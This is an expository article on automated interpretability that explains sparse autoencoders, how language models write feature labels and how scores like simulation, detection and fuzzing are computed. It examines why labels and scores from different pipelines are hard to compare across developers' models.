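# Comparing features across language models by their automatic labels, scores and public repository entries

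## Features, labels and what it means to compare them

A language model is a neural network that reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. To make the prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, which researchers split into units called features. In automated interpretability, a second language model writes a short label for each feature, and researchers score the label by how well it predicts where the feature is active. Public repositories collect the results. Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, for example, describes the site as a public database of features, activations and explanations, among other data from inside models.

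Labels are in plain English and scores are single numbers, so it is easy to compare two models from different developers and see which features they appear to share. The reliability of that comparison depends on how the labels and scores were produced.

### Neurons and why they are hard to label

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each containing a block of neurons called the multilayer perceptron (MLP). In the simplest case, a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to it. The result is the neuron's activation, a number that measures how strongly the neuron responds to the current token.

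A neuron is simple to label if it responds to only one thing, but only some neurons do. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, a mixture that no short phrase covers.

The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in very small networks trained on artificial data. One network had to store five features in only two numbers. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, it stored all five, as directions in the plane pointing to the corners of a pentagon. This arrangement causes interference, because one active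 feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active together. Larger spaces have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions *n*, even though only *n* directions can be exactly perpendicular. If large models work this way, a single neuron overlaps with many stored directions, so we would expect it to respond to a mix of features. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much carries over from their toy networks to real ones.

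### Sparse autoencoders, dictionaries and transcoders

If features are directions, one can try to recover them. The common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large set. Its first half, the encoder, computes

f = ReLU(E x + b)

Here x is the list of activations at one place in the model for one token, E is a matrix with one row per feature, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. In words: the encoder compares x with one pattern per feature, and the feature's activation is positive where the match is strong enough and zero elsewhere. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the input:

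x̂ = D f + c = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

Each column d of the matrix D is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation, sums the results and adds a constant c. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders to keep the squared difference between x and x̂ small, with a penalty on the sum of the activations that pushes most of them to zero. This objective includes no measure of meaning or of what later parts of the model do with x.

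From here on, a feature is one unit of a model's internal activity that researchers study individually, usually one output of an SAE. Some papers call this output a "latent" and use "feature" only for the property of the model that the latent may capture.

An SAE's dictionary is the full set of features it has learned. The dictionary's width is the number of features in it, and its sparsity is how few of them are active on a given token. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give a typical width of 16,384 to 262,144 features, with under 1% active at a time. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a much wider SAE, with 16 million features, on activations from GPT-4.

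Researchers choose an SAE's width, and that choice affects which features they find. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of several widths on one model with 512 neurons. At a width of 512, they found a single feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. At 4,096, they found three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that decode to ordinary characters. If two models have different numbers of features for a subject, the difference may therefore come from the widths of their SAEs.

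Many repositories also hold transcoders. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, 2024) describes these as wider, sparsely active layers that approximate what an MLP layer does to its input, whereas an SAE only reconstructs the activations it receives. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google released both SAEs and transcoders for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

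The contrast between messy neurons and clean features is less sharp than it looked a few years ago. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found many features whose encoder and decoder directions both lie close to those of a single neuron. In late layers, these features are a minority of the dictionary but account for around half or more of all activity. Neurons looked about as clean as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but clearly more mixed over their full range. A label based only on the strongest examples can therefore make a mixed unit seem clean.

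### From feature to label to score

A feature comes out of training as a row, a column and a number. To attach words to it, researchers run a loop that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, set out in detail:

1. They run the model and its SAE over a corpus, that is, a large body of text, and record where each feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens.
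2. For each feature they pick activating examples, which are passages of text on which the feature is active.
3. They show the examples to a language model, the explainer, which writes a label for the pattern it finds.
4. They give the label and a fresh set of passages to a language model, the scorer, which uses the label to predict where the feature is active. The score is the agreement between prediction and fact, and several metrics exist for it.

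One feature was active in phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat". The explainer's label for it began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". Papers also call labels explanations, descriptions or interpretations.

The pipeline is all the choices made in turning activations into labels and scores: corpus, selection of examples, prompts, explainer, scorer and metric. Automation is hard to avoid when there are so many features to label. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labelling a million features at about $200, whereas studies that rely on human inspection typically cover around a hundred. But as Kim and colleagues point out, nobody has a correct label for a learned feature. One language model therefore writes the description and another judges it, and an error that both make can pass unnoticed.

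### Three claims that a comparison can make

Someone who compares a feature in one model with a feature in another may be making any of three claims, none of which follows from the others. The first is that the two labels mean the same thing, so the same words describe the same kind of text in both models. The second is that the two scores are on the same scale, so a label that scores 0.8 in one model describes its feature better than a label that scores 0.7 in the other. The third is that the two features have the same function, so switching either off would change its model's output in the same way.

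For example, two hypothetical models, A and B, come from different developers, and each has a feature labeled "legal contracts".

Suppose that both features are active only on contracts, such as leases and supply agreements, so their labels mean the same thing. Feature A has a score of 0.9 and feature B a score of 0.7. But A's scorer had to distinguish contracts from recipes and football reports, while B's had to distinguish them from statutes and court judgments, which is much harder. The scores are therefore not on the same scale, and their order might reverse if the test passages were swapped.

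Two models can use their features for different things even when the same text activates both features. Suppose two developers use the same pipeline and test passages, so their scores are comparable, and their features get matching labels and both score 0.85. When the features are switched off, model A begins to draft bad contracts and loses track of terms such as "the Lessee", while model B drafts as well as before but stops advising people to consult a lawyer.

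What activates a feature can differ from what the feature does. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each of several thousand features in two Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. The input score measures how closely the feature's direction matches the tokens that activate it, and the output score measures how much strengthening the feature promotes the tokens its direction favours. Few features scored high on both. For example, an early-layer feature responded to the word "primary" but was almost useless for steering the model's text. Steering with a late-layer feature produced fluent sentences about hair, even though its input score was zero. Both scores use short lists of single tokens, so a feature for a whole type of document, such as a contract, could score low on both and still matter.

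In the third variation, by contrast, the two features have the same effect, since switching off either one damages contract drafting in the same way. Feature A is active only in contracts, while feature B is active wherever drafting phrases are likely to come next, including in statutes, privacy policies and terms of service. B's explainer received only examples from contracts, so the two labels are identical even though the features are active on different ranges of text. Paulo and colleagues describe a real feature that resembles B. It makes the model produce words related to reputation, but they found no simple description of the text that activates it. A label can also be too broad. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) found that features labeled for a meaning missed that meaning in Serbian up to four times more often than within English, and the labels did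 not indicate this.

How far two features agree also depends on the measure. Bricken and colleagues compared two one-layer models that differed only in their random starting points, and found a pair of features whose activations correlated at 0.98 but whose effects on the possible next tokens correlated negatively. The negative correlation was mostly noise from tokens that neither model was going to produce. Both features were active inside citations of one journal, and both strongly promoted the full stop that follows. When the researchers weighted effects by the tokens that actually came next, features with similar activations largely had similar effects. These models had only one layer, though, and in a deeper model much more computation can come between a feature and the output.

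Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two features can have the same direction but never be active together, or have perpendicular directions but perfectly correlated activations, even when both SAEs reconstruct their input exactly. They consider two SAEs at the same place in a single model, which is the easier case. Features in different developers' models have directions in different spaces, so their directions cannot be compared directly. This is a large part of the appeal of comparing labels.

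### Why an outside examiner would want this

An examiner working for a regulator or hired by a developer usually sees a model's answers. Two models can compute the same answer in different ways, and testing their answers will not reveal the difference. With comparable labels, an examiner could look up a subject in both models' feature dictionaries and see how each represents it, without learning each model's internals from scratch. When developers publish labels and scores from their own pipelines, the examiner also needs to know whether a difference in scores comes from the models or from the pipelines.

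Rules increasingly call for outside assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and Illinois' SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to have a third party independently audit their compliance every year. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that evaluators rarely if ever receive model internals. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish black-box access, where evaluators can only query a model and read its output, from grey-box access to some internals and white-box access to all of them. An SAE needs activations, which black-box access does not provide. For now, outsiders can attempt to compare features mainly across models with public weights, such as Gemma.

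Labels and scores already exist in large numbers for those models, but they may mostly describe the pipeline rather than the models. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the pipeline and the SAE design on two models, and the pipeline accounted for more of the variation in scores under all four metrics. In one case, on the small model Pythia-160M, the random draw of examples alone produced 59% of the variance and the SAE design less than 7%. However, they compared SAE designs within each model, and two developers' models may well differ by more than two SAE designs do. We can't tell from a gap between two published scores alone whether it comes from the models or the pipelines.

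## Writing a label: the examples, the prompt and the explainer

An explainer labels a feature using only a prompt, often around a thousand tokens long, that contains example passages. Researchers choose the passages' corpus and length, which ones to include and how to mark the feature's activity in them. Teams that choose differently can end up with different labels for the same feature.

### GPT-4 and the neurons of GPT-2

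Current pipelines build on one that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. They gave GPT-4 each passage as a list of tokens, one per line, with the neuron's activation after each token, and asked it to describe the pattern.

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this prompt that Neuronpedia still offers. The explainer receives the five passages that activate the feature most strongly and completes a sentence that begins "the main thing this neuron does is find". Because that opening allows for only one main thing, it suits a feature that responds to a single pattern better than a neuron that responds to several.

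OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Over 1,000 of the labels, about a third of one percent, scored at least 0.8, and most of the neurons they described were not very interesting. Humans wrote better labels than GPT-4 did.

### The corpus and the window

The best-known successor is delphi, an open-source library for SAE features from the research group EleutherAI. Paulo and colleagues describe this pipeline, which they ran on a sample of RedPajama-v2, a large public text collection, split into chunks of 256 tokens. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of a layer's features were never active in this text, and 30% were active no more than 200 times.

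A feature with no activating examples gets no label, so a subject can be missing from a model's labels because the corpus did not cover it. Many of Gemma's inactive features were inactive because of the choice of text. With chunks of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, only 5% of features never activated. With the Pile, a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, 1% never activated, even with chunks of 256 tokens. Paulo and colleagues could label features that were active in both corpora about equally well from either one.

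Corpora differ even within one repository. According to Boggust and colleagues, Neuronpedia's examples come from OpenWebText for GPT-2 small and from the Pile for Gemma 2 2B. EleutherAI also now documents a different default corpus for delphi from the one in the paper, so you can't tell which text a developer's labels are based on just from knowing that they used delphi.

The window is the stretch of text around the active token that goes into the prompt. In delphi it is 32 tokens long, and the active token can be anywhere in it. These models process text from left to right, so an activation depends only on the current token and the text before it. If the active token comes early in the window, most of the text the explainer receives cannot have caused the activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses windows that end at the active token, with up to 32 tokens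 before it. This removes the text that cannot have caused the activation, but that text may be the best clue to a feature that helps the model predict the words that follow.

Paulo and colleagues found that modest changes in window length made little difference to scores, but they expected 32 tokens to be too few for features that stay active over long stretches of text. They left those features for later work. Longer windows would require fewer examples per prompt or a more capable and more expensive explainer.

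### Top examples or the whole range

The choice of examples probably affects a label the most. Researchers can take the passages with the highest activations, draw at random from all activating passages, or sort the passages into bands by activation and draw some from each band (stratified sampling).

Suppose a feature is strongly active on "deposit" and "loan" and weakly active on "bank" in "river bank", and 1,000 passages in the corpus activate it. Of these, 700 are about deposits and loans, with activations between 4 and 10, and 300 are about river banks, with activations between 1 and 3.

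If the prompt contains only the ten strongest passages, all of them are about money, and the explainer writes something like "banking transactions, especially deposits and loans". This label fits those ten passages, but it doesn't cover 30% of the passages on which the feature is active.

If we now sort the 1,000 passages into ten equal bands and take four from each, 12 of the 40 examples are about rivers, because the three weakest bands contain only river banks. A good explainer writes "banking terms such as 'deposit' and 'loan', and the word 'bank' in 'river bank'". A weaker one looks for something that all 40 passages share and writes "nouns in descriptions of places and transactions", which also fits many passages where the feature is inactive.

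This matters when comparing two models. Suppose the second model has a feature that is active on deposits and loans but never on rivers. If both developers use top examples, the two features get the same label and seem to match. If the features are identical, but the first developer uses top examples and the second samples across the activation range, the labels differ and the match is easy to miss.

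The longer label isn't obviously better, because weak activity on river banks might be part of what the feature tracks or might be interference that the SAE failed to remove. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared ways of labelling features in a project for the autumn 2025 cohort of the SPAR research programme. They report that activations below the top band make up over 98% of the total and are much noisier.

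Paulo and colleagues give real examples of both kinds of failure. They score labels in two ways. In detection, the scorer picks out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label. Guessing gives about 0.5 on both. One feature was active on "buffer" in its usual senses and on "buff" and "Buffy". The explainer described only the concept of a buffer when it was given top examples, and that label scored 0.80 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection. It included the other words when it was given examples from across the range, and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93.

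The result was the opposite for a food feature. Top examples produced a clear label about food, eating and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both metrics. Examples from the whole range produced a vague label about tokens near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 in fuzzing and 0.54 in detection, barely better than guessing.

Over some 500 features, the median fuzzing score was 0.73 with top examples and 0.77 with stratified ones, while the median detection scores differed by only 0.02. Single features showed large swings that are not visible in these medians. The test also favours broad sampling, because Paulo and colleagues drew the activating test passages evenly from ten bands. If they had tested only on the strongest passages, as many pipelines do, they would not have seen the weakness of top-example labels.

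Pipelines still differ in which passages they give the explainer. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes a pipeline that sends only top-activating passages to GPT-4o, while *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes sampling across the activation range as typical. The table shows how much the prompts vary.

| Pipeline | Examples per feature | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, OpenAI-style prompt | 5 | strongest |
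| Neuronpedia, EleutherAI-style prompt | 20 | strongest |
| van der Ben and colleagues | up to 10 sentences | strongest |
| Paulo and colleagues | 40 | across the range |
| Kim and colleagues | 20 | 5 from each of four bands |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | up to 30 | up to 10 strongest, plus 5 from each of four bands |

The number of examples matters less. When Paulo and colleagues raised it from 10 to 40, the median fuzzing score rose from 0.73 to 0.76, and the score was no higher with 60 examples.

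### The layout of the prompt and its instructions

Bills and colleagues' list format makes a passage hard to read and roughly four times as long, because it adds a tab, a number and a line break to every token. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* reports that a more natural layout made labels significantly better and greatly reduced the computation needed. In delphi, the passage stays whole, with double angle brackets around the active tokens.

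Researchers can also set a threshold, so that the brackets mark only tokens whose activation is a large enough fraction of the passage's maximum. When EleutherAI first described the pipeline in July 2024, it suggested doing this for features that are active on many tokens. A high threshold hides weak activity within each passage, so its effect is similar to that of choosing top examples. After the passage, Paulo and colleagues also list each marked token's activation, which raised median scores by about 0.01.

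Under the prompt's instructions, the explainer must briefly describe what the examples have in common. It may ignore uninformative examples and must not list several possible interpretations. These rules suit a feature with one meaning, but for the invented bank feature they push the explainer to leave out the rivers or find a vague phrase that covers everything. The prompt also contains a few solved examples, such as passages with "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", followed by the label "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". These show the explainer what length and style its own labels should have. Two developers may therefore get differently worded labels just because they used different solved examples.

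More elaborate prompts have helped less than one might expect. EleutherAI found that asking the explainer to reason step by step before answering led it to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels. Paulo and colleagues later found that step-by-step reasoning used much more computation and brought no significant gain.

The current version of delphi includes a contrastive explainer, which receives up to 15 activating passages and up to five similar passages on which the feature is inactive. If the bank feature were inactive on a passage about mortgages, for example, that passage would show that the label "finance" is too broad.

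### The explainer and what it costs

Larger explainers write better labels, but only up to a point. Paulo and colleagues compared three models and a human, who labelled 100 features:

| Explainer | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 |

They had tuned their prompts on the 70B Llama model, so Claude might have done better with prompts tuned for it. All three models date from 2024. The plateau may be due as much to the prompt and the metrics as to the explainers.

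Some researchers train an explainer specifically to label features. *SAEExplainer* (2026) presents a feature that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature. The trained explainer labeled it as the Dart programming language and some of its core objects, and texts written to fit this label activated the feature strongly. The paper uses this case to illustrate the method's strengths, so the case doesn't show how often the trained explainer does better.

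Kim and colleagues collect three independent labels for each feature and a score for how closely the explainers agree. Readers can use the score to spot labels that depend on which explainer wrote them, but explainers given the same narrow set of examples can agree on a narrow label.

Labelling is cheap enough to do for every feature. EleutherAI estimated that a million labels would cost $160 with GPT-4o mini or $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at prices of 30 July 2024. Running its whole pipeline on 1.5 million GPT-2 features would have cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Paulo and colleagues' figure of $200 per million features is based on models of the same generation. These prices are now two years old, so they are most useful for comparing methods.

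### Labels from effects and from weights

All the labels so far describe the text that activates a feature, but some features are hard to interpret from that text. EleutherAI found one in Pythia, a small model, that was active on various function words and punctuation marks, and the explainer could find no pattern in them. The feature made tokens such as "her", "she" and "herself" more likely. Given a list of those tokens, the explainer could identify the feature as one that promotes female pronouns.

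Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, turned this idea into two methods. The cheaper one, VocabProj, needs no text at all. It computes

w = U · LayerNorm(d)

Here d is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies before its final step, and U is the matrix that turns the model's last activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Each entry of w estimates how much the feature promotes or suppresses one token. The explainer writes a label from the 50 tokens with the highest entries and the 50 with the lowest. The other method, TokenChange, fixes the feature at a high activation while the model processes 32 random passages, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most.

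The researchers tested labels in two ways. For the input test, a language model used the label to write sentences that should activate the feature and sentences that should not. For the output test, a judge saw three sets of texts and used the label to pick the set that the model wrote while the researchers strengthened the feature. Labels from activating text generally did better on the input test, and output-centric labels generally did better on the output test. For features from Gemma 2's residual stream, the running total of activations that passes from layer to layer, the judge chose correctly for 49% of ordinary labels and 57% of VocabProj labels, compared with 33% for guessing. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence usually did best.

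They also compared the labels by hand for 100 features from Gemma Scope, Google's set of SAEs for Gemma 2. They considered only labels that had passed both tests:

| Relation between the two labels | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Each covers a different side of the feature | 23% |
| The VocabProj label is more general | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

One feature was labeled "References to political events and milestones" based on its activating text, while its VocabProj label was about days, weeks and months. Two sound methods gave noticeably different labels to most of these features, even within the same model. So if one developer publishes input labels and another publishes output labels, different wording is weak evidence that the features differ.

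Output-centric labels can also help find prompts that activate features the corpus does not. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma 2 features that were never active in Neuronpedia's data, and wrote prompts from the tokens and labels that their methods produced. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP features. Usually, a single token after the beginning-of-text marker was enough. However, the methods depend on the wording of the explainer's prompt and work poorly for features that no word in the vocabulary expresses, such as a feature for a token's position.

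Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, also do without the explainer. They compare a feature's encoder pattern with the model's representations of input tokens to find which tokens would activate the feature, and its decoder direction with the output tokens to find which ones the feature promotes. This produces a list of tokens, which for one feature in Gemma 2 9B includes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

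They count a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens resemble each other in spelling and in the model's own representation, and if its effect falls on a few tokens. About a quarter of Gemma 2 features meet these criteria on the output side. That share depends on their cut-offs, which they set at the median of one layer, though a Llama model that judged the token lists mostly agreed with their classification. They also found features that direct attention, the mechanism by which a model moves information between tokens. A standard explainer still writes a label for such a feature, because the usual pipeline gives it no way to answer that the feature has no topic.

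Their most useful finding for comparisons across developers is that the layers where semantic features appear differ with the model's architecture. Gemma 2 uses one matrix both to read input tokens and to score output tokens, while Llama 3.1 8B uses two. In Gemma 2, semantic features are common in early and late layers and rarer in between. In Llama, almost no early-layer features pass the output-side test, but many pass the input-side test, and in late layers the reverse is true. Someone who used only VocabProj might conclude that Llama's early layers hold few meaningful features, when those features respond to input tokens instead.

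### Structured labels

Free text allows many descriptions of the same pattern, which makes labels hard to match. Boggust and colleagues replaced it with semantic regexes, a small formal language built after examining thousands of features on Neuronpedia. A *symbol* matches an exact string, a *lexeme* matches a word in all its forms, and a *field* matches a category of meaning. For example, the symbol "color" matches only that string, the lexeme also matches "colors" and "coloring", and the field matches "red" and "blue". A semantic regex can put these elements in sequence, list them as alternatives or restrict them to a given context.

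In tests on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, semantic regexes were about as accurate as free-text labels. To measure consistency, the researchers labeled each of a set of GPT-2 features from five different samples of activating examples and checked how often the labels were identical. They were identical 33.6% of the time for semantic regexes, 12.2% for the OpenAI-style prompt and 0.0% for the EleutherAI-style prompt.

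The experiment compared repeated labels for the same feature. It didn't test whether two similar features get the same label more often, though the paper gives one example: two Gemma features in different layers, both active on "Advertisement", had different free-text labels but the same semantic regex. It seems plausible that the effect would carry over, but nobody has yet measured it across developers' models. Length also explains some of the gap. The median semantic regex had 41 characters, against 55 for the OpenAI-style labels and 139 for the EleutherAI-style ones, and long sentences are rarely identical even when they mean the same thing.

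Short labels can cause false matches. One feature was active on the names of famous musicians, such as Taylor Swift, but its label was the field "musician", which would also fit a feature active on "guitarist". Even with the structured language, two-thirds of the repeated labels were not identical, so an exact-match search could miss a feature that two models share.

### Agents and human experts

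The usual pipeline shows the explainer the evidence only once. To check how well this works, Parkhamchuk and Payne first examined delphi's labels for 50 features of Gemma 2 2B. They judged that 19 failed: seven did not capture the feature's range, seven described the input of a feature better understood by its output, three were unclear or too long, and two were wrong. One of the wrong labels was about "short substrings", but the feature was active on tokens ending in "u".

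They then built an agent, a language model that uses tools over many steps. It could retrieve examples that activated a feature at different strengths, write sentences to test a hypothesis, strengthen the feature and check the effect, and score a draft label. For a feature that seemed to be about video, the agent wrote sentences about music videos. These did not activate the feature, and the agent concluded that the feature's subject was recorded evidence. For the invented bank feature, such an agent could test "river bank", "river" and "bank loan" separately.

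On 27 features, the agent roughly matched delphi. Human interpretability experts, who could test prompts and steer the model on Neuronpedia, scored lower:

| Label writer | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

The embedding metric checks whether the label is closer in meaning to activating passages than to others. The post's summary compares 58% for the humans with 82% and 84% for the automated methods, but the 58% is for detection alone. The gap is about 16 points on the full average and almost disappears on the embedding metric.

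Nearly all of the gap by which the human labels trail therefore comes from the two metrics in which a language model has to apply the label. The experts wrote careful labels with conditions and exceptions. One label specified "so" or "thus" as part of "so far" or "thus far", and "to" as part of "to date". It scored 59% in detection, while delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. An expert described another feature as anticipating a next token related to applications. This label scored 55%, while delphi's label, which described the input, scored 85.5%.

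Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human labels better by their own criteria, and see the results as weak evidence that the features themselves set a ceiling, because many have no clean one-sentence description. The scores fit at least as well with the explanation that detection and fuzzing give higher scores to labels that are easy for a scorer to apply. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it used 27 features from one SAE, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as both explainer and scorer.

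The agent's behaviour points towards the second reading. It tried 45 rewordings of one feature's label, without investigating further, and gained two percentage points. It rarely used its tool for strengthening features, which did not improve its scores. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, or at least $390,000 for a million features, so it is practical only for a small selection of features.

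A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both delphi and the agent. Transluce, a research group that publishes neuron labels for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, also writes several labels per neuron and keeps the highest-scoring one. Of its labels, 90% passed Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test, compared with 86% of labels from a single attempt. A developer who keeps the best of several labels tends to report higher scores than one who publishes the first, even when their models' features are identical.

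## Scoring a label: simulation, detection, fuzzing and later metrics

A label's score depends on both the label and the scorer's task. In the oldest metric, the scorer predicts a number for every token. In most current metrics, it answers yes or no about whole passages or marked tokens. Some newer metrics test how the feature affects the model's output.

### Simulation

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation along with their labels for GPT-2. The scorer sees the label and a passage, and predicts how active the feature is on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. Researchers then pool the tokens from all the test passages and compute the Pearson correlation between true and predicted activations:

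r = Σ(t − t̄)(p − p̄) / √( Σ(t − t̄)² · Σ(p − p̄)² )

Here t is a token's true activation, p is the prediction, and t̄ and p̄ are their averages. The score is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true activations, and about 0 when the scorer guesses.

Take a passage of six tokens:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
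| Prediction | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The true activations average 2 and the predictions average 2.5. The numerator is 50, and the two sums under the square root are 56 and 87.5, so r = 50/√(56 × 87.5) = 50/70 = 0.71. The scorer missed one of the two active tokens and predicted activation on an inactive one, but the score is still fairly high because token 3 contributes 45 of the 50 in the numerator. Doubling all the predictions would not change the score, since correlation does not depend on scale.

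Suppose we add a second passage of six tokens on which the feature is inactive, and the scorer correctly predicts six zeros. Over the 12 pooled tokens, the correlation rises to 0.76. The label and the scorer's two mistakes haven't changed, so simulation scores depend on how much inactive text the test contains. Paulo and colleagues describe the usual mix as the passages that activate the feature most strongly plus some random ones. Oversampling strong passages biases the score but gives steadier results from few examples.

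Published simulation scores vary widely. Paulo and colleagues report a median of 0.29 for features of Gemma 2 9B with a Llama scorer, and 0.33 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, van der Ben and colleagues report means between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on the corpus. The two teams used different SAEs, passages and scorers, so the gap doesn't show that Pythia's features are easier to describe. The tasks may also have differed, because van der Ben and colleagues define simulation per token but, in the prompt they print, instruct the scorer to give one number per text.

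Simulation is also expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with 100 passages each would cost $18,700 with Llama 3.1 70B if the scorer predicts one token at a time. Reading all the predictions at once lowers this to $3,600, but it requires the scorer's probabilities for the prompt tokens, and providers of the best closed models did not offer those probabilities. Detection costs $588 and fuzzing $676.

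### Detection

An SAE feature is zero on nearly all text, so a label mainly predicts whether the feature is active. Paulo and colleagues therefore treat a label as a classifier that separates activating passages from the rest.

In detection, the scorer receives the label and five shuffled, unmarked passages, and classifies each passage as fitting the label (1) or not (0). The last instruction in Paulo and colleagues' prompt mistakenly refers to correctly labelled tokens, which belong to fuzzing, but the prompt's solved examples make the real task clear. Van der Ben and colleagues' prompt has the same error, which seems to have been copied along with the method.

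A common way to turn the answers into a number is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on activating passages and the accuracy on non-activating ones. Suppose a test has ten passages, five of each kind. The scorer recognises 4 of the 5 activating passages and correctly rejects 3 of the 5 others:

balanced accuracy = ½ (4/5 + 3/5) = ½ (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.70

Random guessing scores 0.5, and so does always answering "yes" or always answering "no". Paulo and colleagues use 100 passages of each kind, so their plain accuracy equals balanced accuracy.

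Van der Ben and colleagues instead report the AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It equals the chance that a random activating passage gets a higher rating than a random non-activating one, with ties counting as half. When the scorer can only answer 0 or 1, the AUC equals the balanced accuracy. The choice of passages matters more than which of these two metrics is reported. Van der Ben and colleagues test each label on only the ten most strongly activating passages and ten random ones.

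*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight tests for comparing SAEs, includes a version of detection in which most passages are random. For each feature, GPT-4o mini judges 14 passages: ten random ones, the two that activate the feature most strongly, and two drawn with a probability that grows with their activation. The score is the fraction it judges correctly, so if none of the random passages activates the feature, a scorer that always answers "no" gets 10 out of 14, or 0.71. That is close to the 0.70 in the example above, where the scorer did learn something from the label.

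The uneven mix also hides what kind of mistakes the scorer makes. A scorer that finds all four activating passages but raises two false alarms gets 12 out of 14, or 0.86, and has a balanced accuracy of 0.90. A scorer that rejects every random passage but misses two of the four activating ones also gets 0.86, but its balanced accuracy is 0.75.

### Fuzzing

In fuzzing, the scorer receives the label and passages with some tokens marked by angle brackets. It outputs 1 if every marked token fits the label and 0 otherwise. The score is again an accuracy or an AUC, and guessing gives 0.5.

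The marks in fuzzing show the scorer where to look, so fuzzing tests whether a label describes the right tokens. One of Paulo and colleagues' features was active on verbs such as "is" and "is needed", and its label described verbs that link a subject to further information. The label scored 0.90 in fuzzing because the scorer could easily check whether a marked word was such a verb. It scored 0.43 in detection, worse than guessing, because these verbs are common in English and the label didn't describe which of them activate the feature.

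Another label, for web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 in fuzzing but 0.19 in simulation. Simulation required the scorer to work out which parts of an address activate the feature, while fuzzing only required it to tell marked addresses from marked words unrelated to addresses.

Paulo and colleagues put the wrong marks in non-activating passages, while van der Ben and colleagues describe a version that puts them in activating passages. The second version should be harder, because the scorer can't reject a passage by its subject alone.

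### Embeddings, surprisal and interventions

Paulo and colleagues propose two further metrics that use the same activating and non-activating passages but require no yes-or-no answers. In embedding scoring, a small model turns the label and each passage into lists of numbers, and the similarity between the two lists is used to predict whether the passage activates the feature. In surprisal scoring, a language model measures how much more probable a passage is when it follows the label instead of the phrase "Various unrelated sentences". Both scores are AUCs, where guessing gives 0.5. Embedding scoring costs only about $50 for 100,000 features, so it is useful for a first sort. However, it favors labels that share a subject with the activating passages. It did badly with a label about logical connectives, because sentences that contain "plus" don't resemble a description of connectives.

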